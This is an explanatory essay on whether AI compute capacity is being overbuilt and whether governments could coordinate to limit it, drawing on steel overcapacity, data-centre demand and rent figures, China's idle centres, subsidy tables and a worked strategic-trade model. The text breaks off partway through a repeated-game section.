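# Can states coordinate to limit an overbuild of AI compute capacity?

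## What would count as an overbuild of AI compute?

Compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It comes from specialised chips, and the largest data centres that house them draw as much electricity as a city. Companies are spending very large sums on these data centres and many governments are adding public money, so some economists have begun to ask whether the world will end up with too much compute. Governments have faced a similar problem in steel, where they have tried since the 1970s, mostly without success, to eliminate surplus mills. Whether they could do better with compute depends first on what "too much" means, which an investor, a trade official and a safety researcher would each define differently.

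### From chip to data centre

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations AI uses, mainly multiplying large grids of numbers. Its thousands of small cores work in parallel, which makes it several orders of magnitude faster at this arithmetic than an ordinary processor, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), a study by economists at the Bank of Italy. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and the leading designer is the American company Nvidia.

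Developers use these chips for training and inference. In training, a model learns patterns from a large body of data. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that a recent frontier training run took around 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. In inference, the trained model responds to users. The same site can do both, so it is hard to tell from outside a building which one is happening inside.

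Nvidia designs its chips but doesn't make them. A fabrication plant, usually owned by TSMC in Taiwan, prints the circuits on silicon wafers, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Memory producers supply high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. A packaging plant then joins processor and memory into one unit. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains that packaging used to be a cheap last step but now helps to determine how fast the product runs and how many usable units come off the line. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro mount the packaged chips in racks, often in Mexico or Asia, and ship the racks to a data centre. The data centre's owner uses the machines or rents them out by the hour. OpenAI and Anthropic,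 two leading AI developers, have mostly rented.

Very few firms control some of these steps. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the concentration of each on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of firms' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. Advanced lithography scores 10,000, packaging 8,100 and high-bandwidth memory 4,174. Cloud computing, the rental business at the end of the chain, scores 1,410, below the 1,800 at which American authorities call a market highly concentrated.

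### Why people count compute in gigawatts

An AI data centre is a building, or a cluster of buildings, that houses, powers and cools AI chips. Its size is usually given in megawatts or gigawatts of electric power. Floor space would be a poor measure because the chips are packed so closely together. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer by the research group Epoch AI, one Nvidia rack a little over two metres tall holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Power is also a useful measure because companies can build only where they can get enough of it, and because outsiders can estimate it from satellite images of the cooling equipment, which stands outdoors.

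One gigawatt is roughly the average electricity use of Seattle. The chairman of Foxconn, which assembles servers, said a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest systems would cost up to $47 billion for as many as 3,557 racks, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* (June 2026).

A site's size in gigawatts depends on what is counted. In its database of 99 large AI data centres, Epoch AI counts 15.7 gigawatts for the computing equipment alone and 20.4 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads included. The amount of computing power per gigawatt also varies. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, which serves Anthropic, has about a quarter more power than the site in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle runs for OpenAI (1,037 megawatts against 824). But Abilene has more powerful chips, and New Carlisle delivers about a fifth less computing power. A ceiling on gigawatts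 would therefore still let an owner add computing power by replacing old chips with new ones.

### Capacity, demand and use

An industry's excess capacity is how much more it could produce than is demanded. Steel is a clear example because the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, publishes the figures every year. Its *Global steelmaking capacity reaches new highs* (2026) estimates that the world's mills could have made 2,445 million tonnes in 2025, of which 640 million tonnes was excess. Demand was therefore about 1,805 million tonnes, or 74% of capacity.

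The utilisation rate is the share of capacity that is in use. The OECD puts it at 76% for steel in 2025, dividing production by capacity. This is slightly higher than the 74% obtained by dividing demand by capacity. The OECD considers 76% well below what the industry can sustain. Mills with high fixed costs would rather sell cheaply than stand idle, and the surplus lowers prices for all producers, including those that added no capacity.

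These ratios should not be applied directly to compute. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres typically draw 60 to 80% of the power they could, because of maintenance and idle time. Utilisation of 76%, which is a sign of crisis in the steel industry, is therefore normal for a data centre with a full order book.

Whether compute is overbuilt depends on rental prices as much as on how much of it is used. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 GPUs costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and $0.2 million a year to run, while cloud companies quoted rents of at least $6.6 million a year. To cover running costs and recover the installation cost in four years, ignoring interest, the owner would need to earn about $1.3 million a year from the rack. At the lowest quoted rent, it would earn that if it were rented only a fifth of the time. If rents fell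 by 85%, it would lose money even if it were rented all the time.

### Three kinds of overbuild

In the commercial sense, which is the one investors use, compute is overbuilt when customers will not pay enough to cover its cost. The utilisation rate alone cannot show this, because chips can be fully used at prices that don't cover their cost. It also depends on future demand, since a site that looks excessive in its first year may fill up in its third, if its chips are not obsolete by then.

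A subsidised overbuild is compute that nobody would have built without state support. Trade officials care about this kind of overbuild because it may harm competitors abroad. It is hard to identify because one has to know what a company would have done without the subsidy. If the company would have built anyway, the subsidy adds no capacity. Capacity that depends on state support is not always wasteful, since a state may have good reason to pay for a university supercomputer that no investor would fund.

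A safety overbuild is compute that lets AI advance faster than its risks can be managed, whether or not there is demand for that compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) addresses this kind of overbuild. It proposes a treaty against building AI that far surpasses people before it is safe to do so. The paper raises concerns about chip factories because a factory can produce chips for many years. The greatest concern it raises is that a country could join the agreement, build up a supply chain and then withdraw.

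A data centre can be a safety overbuild without being a commercial or subsidised one, and the reverse is also true. Imagine two data centres, Alder and Birch. A private company builds Alder, a one-gigawatt site, with its own money. Customers book every hour, and their rents add up to twice what the site cost. The largest customer uses it to train a model that can break into the control systems of power grids, a year before anyone knows how to keep such a model in check. Alder is a safety overbuild, though no investor or trade official would find anything wrong with it. Birch is a twenty-megawatt site that a regional government paid for in the hope of attracting start-ups. Few came, and most of the racks are switched off. Birch is an overbuild in both the commercial and the subsidised sense, but it poses almost no danger because it is small and mostly idle.

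That last judgement depends on how much capacity is idle. The owner of idle chips can switch them on or sell time on them at a discount, so several gigawatts of Birches would be a reserve that a developer could use for a dangerous training run at short notice.

The remedies also differ. Losses eventually discourage investors from repeating a commercial overbuild. Governments can respond to subsidised capacity with trade remedies, which are duties on imports that are subsidised or sold below their normal value. Neither would affect Alder, which is profitable and takes no subsidy. Better methods of controlling AI would shrink a safety overbuild, though not the other kinds, even if no chips were removed. An agreement modelled on the steel talks would aim to reduce surplus capacity and subsidies, and it could achieve both without reducing the safety problem.

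### Aaronson's "new steel"

The comparison with steel owes much to Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor of international affairs at George Washington University. In a short commentary for Fortune, *AI could become the 'new steel' as overcapacity risk goes unnoticed*, Aaronson (2024) points out that governments have long treated steel as essential to growth and national security, and that they kept protecting their own mills after the world had more steel than it needed. Many governments now talk about AI in the same terms, and she expects the same result. Each country's investment is understandable on its own, but together the investments could produce more AI than anyone wants.

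She then lists possible consequences. States that want to keep their AI industries alive might dump the surplus abroad, which would make the technology easier for criminals to get. Firms and governments might drop safeguards to attract capital. Countries might hoard data or restrict access to technology, making it harder to cooperate on problems such as climate change. Money spent on surplus AI would also be unavailable for other uses. She asks governments to address the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

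The commentary establishes that a lot of public money is going into AI. More than 60 countries were spending on it, by her reading of a 2023 review of policies reported to the OECD. The European Union had provided about $1 billion a year since 2018, and Saudi Arabia had announced a plan to invest some $40 billion. The rest is conjecture, which she signals with "could" and "may" at nearly every step. She gives no figure for the supply of AI or for the demand, so she has no estimate of a surplus comparable to the OECD's 640 million tonnes. It is also unclear what the surplus would consist of, because the spending she cites covers research and the spread of AI as well as its production, and much of that spending adds no chips.

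Another problem with Aaronson's list of harms is that not all of them require a surplus. Dumping does, but rivalry alone could lead to hoarding data or dropping safeguards to win investment, even if demand for data centres exceeded supply everywhere. Some of the harms she fears therefore belong under safety overbuild, and would remain a concern even if she were wrong about the glut.

Others have made related arguments, though mostly about goods. *How is innovation competition exacerbating global overcapacity?* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argues that the contest for supremacy in semiconductors and AI has made overcapacity particularly acute, but the Chinese exports it singles out are solar panels, electronics and electric vehicles. Aaronson has also turned to goods. In *AI-Enabled Manufacturing Will Change How, When and Where Goods Are Made* (2026), she and Michael Moreno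 argue that if countries all equip their factories with expensive AI, they may have to keep production lines running whatever the demand. The reasoning is the same as in the 2024 piece, except that the surplus is now in manufactured goods made using AI.

Aaronson's most detailed evidence on compute is in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (2025), an article in the Journal of World Trade. She uses "AI nationalism" for policies that build up a country's own AI and may put foreign competitors at a disadvantage. The European Union is paying for supercomputers, which it calls AI factories, and reserves them for European users. About seventeen Chinese city governments promised start-ups vouchers for time in state-run data centres. The United States has a pilot programme that gives its researchers access to computing, and since 2022 it has restricted the sale of advanced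 chips to China. Aaronson calls her cases "selective, descriptive and incomplete", and notes that most countries have adopted no such policies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every country is building up compute.

The article is about discrimination and lost trust, and it describes something closer to scarcity than to glut. The Chinese cities offered their vouchers because start-ups faced rising data-centre costs, which Aaronson attributes to the American controls. China's complaint is that the United States refuses to sell, whereas governments in steel disputes complain that a rival sells too much, too cheaply. Still, this scarcity could lead to a surplus later. Aaronson quotes Zhang Yunquan, a Chinese computer scientist and political adviser, who warned that if China falls behind in building its own AI, "we may face the risk of being sanctioned and suppressed". A government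 that reasons this way will want its own chips and data centres, however many the rest of the world already has.

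## Is AI compute being overbuilt, and are states the cause?

At the end of 2026, AI companies still want more good compute than they can get, though rental prices have begun to slip. Private companies are paying for most of the construction. Governments have caused one clear surplus, in China, where local authorities built hundreds of data centres that attract few customers.

### The shortage

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft will together invest roughly $750 billion in 2026, almost all of it in AI infrastructure, according to *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers* (MacCarthy, 2026). The credit-rating agency Moody's puts the total for those four plus Oracle and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, at $785 billion, rising to almost $1 trillion in 2027 (Fortune, 2026). The six have also signed data-centre leases worth more than $1.2 trillion.

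Supply still lags demand. The investment bank Morgan Stanley, whose figures MacCarthy takes from the Wall Street Journal, expects demand for about 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027 and only 51 gigawatts of new facilities. For 2028 it expects demand for 86 gigawatts and a supply of 68, which would increase the shortfall from 9% of demand to 21%. The brokerage Jefferies found a far wider gap in 2025, with 8.9 gigawatts in operation against demand for 21.1, according to *AI Data Center Demand Outstrips Supply by 12 GW* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI. The two firms are probably counting different things, because a 58% shortfall could hardly shrink to 9% in two years if the shortage is as persistent as Jefferies believes. The published figures also leave out price, and developers might want less capacity if rents doubled.

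Shortages of electricity and parts are limiting the supply of AI compute. Gartner (2026), a research firm, expects data centres' power demand to rise from 104 gigawatts in 2025 to 132 in 2026, and considers available power the limit on AI capacity. Memory chips are also scarce, and Shepherd (2026), in *AI infrastructure spending to top $2 trillion next year*, reports that their rising price will make AI servers more expensive. Gartner forecasts that global spending on AI servers will rise 81% in 2027, to $957 billion. Computing power will grow more slowly than spending, because some of the increase will only pay for higher memory prices.

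Companies measure AI use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. MacCarthy notes that Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024 and more than 3.2 quadrillion two years later, about 330 times as many. This overstates the growth in demand, since some tokens serve free features and newer models need less computing for each one. Revenue is a better measure, and it is also growing quickly. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion from AI services in the first half of 2026, up from $1.1 billion a year earlier.

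### The evidence for a glut

The best-known estimate of a glut also comes from Gartner. In October 2026 its analyst Will Sommer forecast that AI providers would spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030 (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *More than $3.5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending at risk by 2030*). The owners of the data centres would need $8.5 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to cover their investment and financing costs and earn a 12% return. Sommer expects businesses and consumers to pay at most $3.6 trillion attributable to those data centres. Gartner (2026) warns that owners might have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of their spending.

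The comparison is somewhat unfair to the owners because it stops in 2030. A data centre that opens that year will earn most of its money later, and by then annual spending will be close to $2 trillion, according to *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026). Some of the gap would close with time. But Gartner doesn't expect a 12% return before the end of 2032, and chips age fast enough that two years is a long wait. The revenue forecast is the weaker part of the comparison, because it is hard to predict sales in 2030 when one of the largest sellers has just grown fifteenfold in a year.

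AI developers probably pay much of their compute rent with their investors' money. This would explain how cloud companies can charge such high rents when Gartner's numbers suggest that the final customers pay little. In the estimates by Carpinelli and colleagues, the lowest quoted rent would pay for a rack of chips in less than a year. Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over the coming decade, or about $52 billion a year on average, while its revenue in early 2026 was running at about $33 billion a year. Morgan Stanley's estimate of how much compute such developers want and Gartner's estimate of how much their customers will pay for can both be right as long as investors make up the difference.

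Investors have become more nervous. CoreWeave pays 7% on most of its debt, which is backed by contracts with creditworthy customers. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15 to 16%. AI shares also fell in early November, but that is poor evidence of a glut. Shareholders were worried that U.S. construction would slow down, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026). Morgan Stanley thought about five gigawatts might open in 2029, a year late, and called the sell-off excessive. Such delays would prolong the shortage.

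The rental market offers more direct evidence. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. In December, the same outlet's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who had seen start-ups quietly offering capacity they had rented and no longer wanted. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that SpaceX, which owns very large AI data centres, cut the rent of its Nvidia Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11, and that Anthropic handed some chips back.

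A 29% cut is large, but by Carpinelli and colleagues' figures it still leaves a fully booked rack very profitable. The margin is smaller for anyone who bought expensive memory or borrowed at 15%. A few weeks of falling rents may also prove temporary. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) found that GPU rents and token prices moved in opposite directions over the whole of 2026, although investors treat both as measures of the same demand.

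Some of the electricity demand on utilities' waiting lists is duplicated. A company planning one 500-megawatt data centre may ask three utilities for power and build wherever it gets an answer first, so the lists show 1,500 megawatts of demand. MacCarthy reports that utilities have known about these "phantom" data centres for some time and that new requirements have begun to clear them from the lists. A government that planned power stations from the uncorrected lists would build too many. The duplicates are little evidence of an overbuild of chips, though, because companies don't buy chips for the duplicate requests.

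### How a shortage can become a glut

MacCarthy thinks AI compute is scarce now and will be overbuilt later. He expects the same thing to happen with AI data centres as with railways and internet cables, where scarcity attracted more investment than customers could eventually support.

Overbuilding is possible because data centres take so long to open after they are ordered. In the United States, a project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. A company that approves a site in late 2026 because rents are high will open it around late 2028, as will competitors who responded to the same rents. None of them can tell how many others are building, and by the time rents fall they have already paid for the buildings.

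The shortage would disappear if companies wanted only about a fifth less capacity in 2028 than Morgan Stanley expects, 68 gigawatts instead of 86. Demand could fall short if AI developers run out of investors' money or if models come to need less computing.

Telephone and internet companies overbuilt in the 1990s. The US Commerce Department said internet traffic would double every 100 days, and companies laid millions of miles of optical fibre to carry it. Fierce Network's *Will data centers follow fiber as the new tech ‘glut’?* recounts that by 2002 customers were using 2.7% of the fibre laid in the preceding few years. The unused fibre could stay in the ground until customers needed it. An AI chip loses most of its value within four years even if it stands idle, so its owner has a stronger reason to rent it out at almost any price that covers the electricity.

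### China's idle data centres

China has had a surplus of AI compute since at least 2025. That year Fierce Network reported that local governments had cancelled more than 100 data-centre projects in 18 months and that the state had set up a national cloud service to sell the excess. It also reported that Chinese AI computing power was running at around 20 to 30% of capacity, but that figure comes from Reuters, whose sources were describing only some data centres.

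Later figures are a little higher. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, estimates that Chinese AI data centres offered 3.8 billion card-hours (a card-hour is one chip available for one hour) in 2025, of which customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8%. A research institute of the server maker Inspur puts average use at about 30%. Both figures appear in *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026), a Chinese business commentary on the country's 500 AI computing centres.

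Such percentages depend heavily on what one measures. *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), lists five measures: how full the racks are, how many machines are switched on, how heavily the chips are used, how much of their work advances a training run, and how much of it customers pay for. It describes a thousand-chip centre in a western city where less than half the racks held equipment and the installed servers ran at under 30%. That centre's utilisation was under 50% by rack space, under 30% by server use, or under 15% if one multiplies the two.

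The 2.4 billion unused card-hours are equivalent to about 270,000 chips sitting idle for a full year. By December 2025, OpenAI's Abilene site alone was running an estimated 100,000 newer and much faster chips, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The Chinese count probably covers only part of the country's chips, so the actual number of idle chips may be several times higher. Even then, the surplus would be small compared with what American companies are adding.

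Local governments caused most of China's overbuild. 赛格大道 explains that officials have targets for money invested, racks installed and theoretical computing power. A data centre meets all of these on the day it opens, even if it has no customers. In 2024 there were 458 tenders for AI computing centres across the country, and one county in Shandong planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan (about $200 million). Many of these centres are overbuilt in both the commercial and the subsidised sense.

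Chinese AI companies are short of compute. Alibaba's chief executive said that hardly a single card in its cloud servers was idle. China's main chip manufacturer can make about 2.6 million AI chips a year, according to 赛格大道, while demand for domestic AI chips exceeds 4.2 million, so Chinese companies also rent or build compute capacity in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (Yicai Global, 2026) quotes Zheng Zheng, a Shanghai network executive, who told an industry conference that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time."

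Zheng's explanation is that compute is less interchangeable than it looks. Training needs large clusters, the places with cheap power have few customers, and chips that are busy in the afternoon sit idle at night. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, adds that much of the older and weaker equipment is incompatible with the software customers use. This limits what a national resale scheme can do, because a buyer who needs ten thousand linked chips has no use for ten remote centres with a thousand each. This surplus is also less dangerous as a reserve for training a powerful model for the same reasons. According to the Guancha analysis, a thousand poorly connected chips can do less than two hundred well-tuned ones.

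Some analysts doubt that the surplus is as large as people say. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, call the view that China's data centres are empty a lazy assumption. They mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities, building by building, and counted over 24 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 56 in the United States. They also found that earlier estimates of Chinese capacity differed by a factor of fifteen, so utilisation rates based on those estimates may be unreliable. Their objection applies mostly to claims about the whole country, such as the estimate, repeated by JPMorgan, that 80% of Chinese data centres may be idle. It doesn't answer the criticism of the county governments' projects.

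Beijing has tried to restrain data centre construction. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the national planning agency had reviewed the sector, that new projects had to show a contract for power and a minimum rate of use, and that local governments could no longer take part in small projects. Construction continued. Official figures put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second) at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), and at 2.45 million by June 2026, a rise of 54% in six months. Nearly 400 more centres are planned or under construction. Some of this growth is for companies that need the capacity, but *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a nationwide scramble for data centres, with towns and counties now outbidding major cities.

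Other policies have worked against the restraint. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips, and the Financial Times reported that several provinces were cutting power bills by up to half for data centres with Chinese chips. Both measures help Chinese chipmakers but also steer new centres towards the hardware that customers find hardest to use.

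### What governments pay

Most governments with AI ambitions support compute. The table lists sums they have announced, converted at the exchange rates of the time.

| Government | Support | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Grants for chip factories under the CHIPS and Science Act (2022) | $39 billion |
| United States | Tax credit for chip factories | 35% of the investment, with no ceiling |
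| Virginia | Exemption of data-centre equipment from sales tax | $928 million in fiscal year 2023 |
| European Union | Fund for AI gigafactories (February 2025) | €20 billion ($21 billion) |
| Saudi Arabia | AI investment plan (2024) | $40 billion |
| China | Third national chip fund (May 2024) | 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) |
| Japan | Support for AI and chips until 2030 (November 2024) | ¥10 trillion ($65 billion) |
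| South Korea | AI budget for 2026 | 10.1 trillion won ($7 billion) |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, over five years (March 2024) | 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) |

Without the two tax breaks, these sums total about $220 billion. That is less than a third of what the four American companies are investing in 2026 alone, and governments will spread most of the money over several years. Much of it also pays for things other than AI compute. The American, Chinese and Japanese chip programmes also support factories that make chips for cars and phones.

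The list leaves out most American states' tax exemptions, China's provincial funds and most Gulf investment. Gulf money is hard to classify because a sovereign fund may be looking for a profit like any other investor. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, was an early investor in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture. In October 2025 it joined BlackRock and others in agreeing to buy the American company Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion, though buying an existing company adds no capacity in itself.

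Some announced money has also produced nothing yet. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its planned gigafactories, which are very large AI data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that no construction had begun a year later. By contrast, OpenAI's Abilene site received its first chips in June 2025 and was using more than 200 megawatts by December.

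### What companies would build without the support

Most of the AI compute being built in the United States would be built even without tax breaks. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre over a twelve-year life and estimated its value to the owner at about $10 billion. Losing the usual state tax breaks would reduce that by $338 million, or a little over 3%. Losing the federal rule that lets companies write off equipment immediately would reduce it by $61 million. The data centre would still be worth building after either loss.

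The tax breaks have more influence on where a company builds than on whether it builds. A 3% difference can lead a company to choose Ohio over Virginia if the two are otherwise alike. Each state therefore has a reason to match its neighbour's exemption, and they all give up revenue for data centres that one of them would have had anyway.

These results are based on the rents of early 2026, when a 100-megawatt site could take in nearly $200 million a month. The paper calls its conclusions tentative and notes that much of the relevant information is proprietary. If rents fell far enough for a typical project only to break even, a 3% subsidy would determine whether many projects went ahead. Public money may therefore do little to cause a glut but still prolong one by keeping open capacity that its owners would otherwise close.

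Some American chip factories would probably not exist without the CHIPS Act grants and the tax credit, which exist because companies found it cheaper to build in Asia. Without that support, the same companies might have built the factories elsewhere. In China, most of the idle county data centres would not have been built anywhere without state support.

### Power, credit and purchases

Some government help costs little but is worth a lot to the companies that receive it, and the most valuable kind is speed. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt site $543 million. That is about 60% more than losing the state tax breaks would cost, and also more than a doubling of the electricity price would cost. Getting a project its land, permits and grid connection a year sooner is therefore worth more to the owner than the tax breaks. Much American support takes this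 form. Fortune reports that Morgan Stanley expects Washington to keep helping through permitting reform, energy policy and industrial incentives, and sees local decisions, including bans on new data centres in some places, as the main political obstacle.

The same help can attract data centres on a large scale where there are customers, as in the Chinese city of Ulanqab. The city is close to Beijing and has cheap electricity and a supportive government. By June 2026 it had 12.5 gigawatts of data centres in operation or planned, compared with about 1.2 gigawatts online in 2025, according to 赛格大道.

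A loan guarantee costs a government little unless the borrower defaults. Suppose a company like CoreWeave wants to borrow $10 billion. At 15.5% it would pay $1.55 billion a year in interest, but with a government guarantee it might pay 7%, or $700 million. The guarantee would then save the company $850 million a year, but it wouldn't appear in a list of subsidies unless the company defaulted. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal guarantee for AI borrowing, then took the remark back within a day. The same month, the US Department of Energy lent $1 billion towards restarting a Three Mile Island nuclear reactor whose output Microsoft had already agreed to buy.

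Governments can also create or remove demand. China's rule on foreign chips gives its own chipmakers a market among state-funded data centres, however good their products are. American restrictions have reduced demand for some owners' compute, which can add to a surplus without the government buying any chips. Parekh expects new limits on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to free capacity there and, in the short term, to make more of it available to American developers.

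## Why do states build capacity that leaves them jointly worse off?

A government can make its country richer by subsidising an exporter, as long as rival governments don't do the same. If they all subsidise, the producing countries end up poorer than if none had, although their customers gain. The economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed this with a model in 1985. Their model explains why governments start paying subsidies, but not why surplus plants stay open for decades after demand has fallen.

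### The subsidy game

Two countries, North and South, each have one firm. The firms make the same product and sell all of it in a third country. North's firm makes *x* units and South's makes *y*. The price is *a* − (*x* + *y*), so each additional unit lowers the price of all units by 1. A unit costs *c* to make, and *a* − *c* is 12, so each firm earns a margin of 12 − *x* − *y* per unit, plus any subsidy.

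The governments move first. North announces a subsidy of *s* per unit and South a subsidy of *t*. The firms then choose their outputs simultaneously. North's firm earns *x*(12 − *x* − *y* + *s*), which is highest when *x* = (12 + *s* − *y*)/2. The same reasoning for South's firm gives *y* = (12 + *t* − *x*)/2. Solving the two equations together gives:

*x* = (12 + 2*s* − *t*)/3 and *y* = (12 + 2*t* − *s*)/3

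A country's welfare is its firm's profit minus the subsidy. The subsidy cancels out, because the firm receives exactly what the taxpayers pay, so North's welfare is output times margin:

*W* = *x*(12 − *x* − *y*) = (12 + 2*s* − *t*)(12 − *s* − *t*)/9

With no subsidies, each firm makes 4 units at a margin of 4, and each country gets 16.

If only North pays a subsidy, *t* = 0 and North's welfare is (12 + 2*s*)(12 − *s*)/9, which is highest at *s* = 3. North's firm then makes 6 units and South's makes 3, and the margin falls to 3. North gets 18 and South gets 9.

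North gains only because South's firm cuts its output from 4 units to 3, knowing that its subsidised rival will produce more. If the subsidy were secret, South's firm would still make 4 units, North's would make 5.5, and North's welfare would be 13.75, less than with no subsidy.

South's government can subsidize its firm too. Each government's best subsidy is a quarter of the difference between 12 and the other's subsidy, so both are choosing their best response when each pays 2.4. Each firm then makes 4.8 units at a margin of 2.4 before the subsidy, and each country gets 11.52. Neither government can do better by changing its subsidy alone. If North stopped paying while South continued, for example, North would get only 10.24.

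*Strategic Trade Policy* (Brander, 1995) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

| Policy | Output, North and South | Margin | Welfare, North and South | Buyers' surplus | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidies | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 | 32 | 64 |
| North pays 3 | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 | 40.5 | 67.5 |
| Both pay 2.4 | 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 and 11.52 | 46.08 | 69.12 |
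| Both tax exports by 3 | 3 and 3 | 6 | 18 and 18 | 18 | 54 |

### Who gains from the subsidies

Buyers' surplus is the difference between what customers would be willing to pay and what they do pay. In this model it is half the square of total output. When both governments subsidise, output rises from 8 to 9.6 and buyers' surplus from 32 to 46.08. Buyers gain 14.08, more than the 8.96 that the two producing countries together lose, so the world is better off overall.

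This happens because two firms with no other competitors keep output low and prices high, and the subsidies partly correct that. The world total would be highest, at 72, if output were 12 and the price equalled the cost. An industry with many competing firms would already produce close to 12. A subsidy of 2.4 would then raise output to 14.4. Buyers would still gain, but the world total would fall to 69.12 because the last units would cost more to make than they were worth to anyone.

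When both governments subsidize their firms, each firm's profit, including the subsidy, rises from 16 to 23.04, while each country's taxpayers lose 11.52. A firm therefore has good reason to lobby for subsidies even if it knows the other government will match them.

Both governments would gain more by taxing exports than by just ending the subsidies. *Pareto Improvements To Free Trade In An Infinitely Repeated Dynamic Game* (Green and Landrigan, 2007) shows that this is the only way both can do better than under free trade. In the numerical example, a tax of 3 per unit reduces total output to 6 and gives each country 18, as much as North got by subsidising alone. Compared with no subsidies, the producers gain 4 in total and the buyers lose 14. Buyers have reason to be wary of any agreement among producers to limit capacity, since it could turn into a cartel.

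Most real countries both produce and buy. If North's own citizens bought about a third of the output, their gain from lower prices would slightly outweigh what North loses in the subsidy war. A country that mostly buys would want the subsidies to continue. Buyers of compute include start-ups, universities and countries with no chip industry, all of which would benefit from a glut that lowered rental prices.

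Buyers' surplus leaves out harm that buyers do to other people. If cheap compute helped someone train a dangerous AI model, the lower price would still count as a gain. The economic model's favourable result for subsidies therefore doesn't apply to an overbuild that makes AI less safe.

### What the model leaves out

Raising a dollar of public money costs the economy more than a dollar, because taxes discourage work and investment. Brander cites estimates between $1.17 and $1.56. At $1.17, North's best subsidy falls from 3 to about 1, and its gain from 2 to about 0.3. Above $1.33, North shouldn't subsidise at all. For the world as a whole, two subsidies of 2.4 turn from a gain into a loss above $1.22. *A Rationale for the WTO Prohibition of Export Subsidies* (Collie, 2000) uses this extra cost to justify the World Trade Organization (WTO) ban on export subsidies.

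The case for subsidies also depends on how firms compete. Brander explains that if they choose prices instead of quantities, the best policy becomes an export tax. Owners of steel mills and data centres choose their capacity long before they know the price, which is closer to the original model, where firms choose quantities. If North had many firms and South few, North's subsidy would mostly make its own firms undercut one another. If new firms could enter until nobody earned more than a normal return, there would be no profits to capture from abroad.

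The incentive to subsidise research is harder to dismiss. Spencer and Brander's *International R & D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* finds that here too, countries all end up worse off when each tries to win a larger share of a profitable industry. Brander reports that later work by Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger found an incentive to subsidise cost-cutting research whether firms compete on price or on quantity. WTO rules are also more permissive towards research subsidies than export subsidies.

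The model has no fixed costs. If each plant cost 14 per period to own, whatever it produced, each country would have 2 left without subsidies. If both subsidised, each country would lose 2.48 per period, but each firm would still make a profit of 9.04 because of the subsidy, so neither firm would want to close. The firms in the model also sell everything they make, so it has no idle capacity of the kind the OECD measures in steel, and no stranded plants (plants that can no longer earn back what they cost).

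It also leaves out security. A government that fears a blockade or an embargo may want production at home even at a loss. If both governments therefore placed an extra value of 2 on each unit made at home, their subsidies would double to 4.8 and each country's income from the industry would fall to 4.48, though each government might still consider the money well spent.

I think this matters more than the profit motive for explaining actual subsidies.

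The possible gain from capturing foreign profits is small once the true cost of public money is included, and governments subsidise even industries with hardly any profits to capture.

### Restraint in a repeated game

Governments deal with one another year after year, so a country that cheats today may suffer for it later. Suppose North and South agree to pay no subsidies. If one cheats, the other finds out after *L* periods, and both then subsidise for ever.

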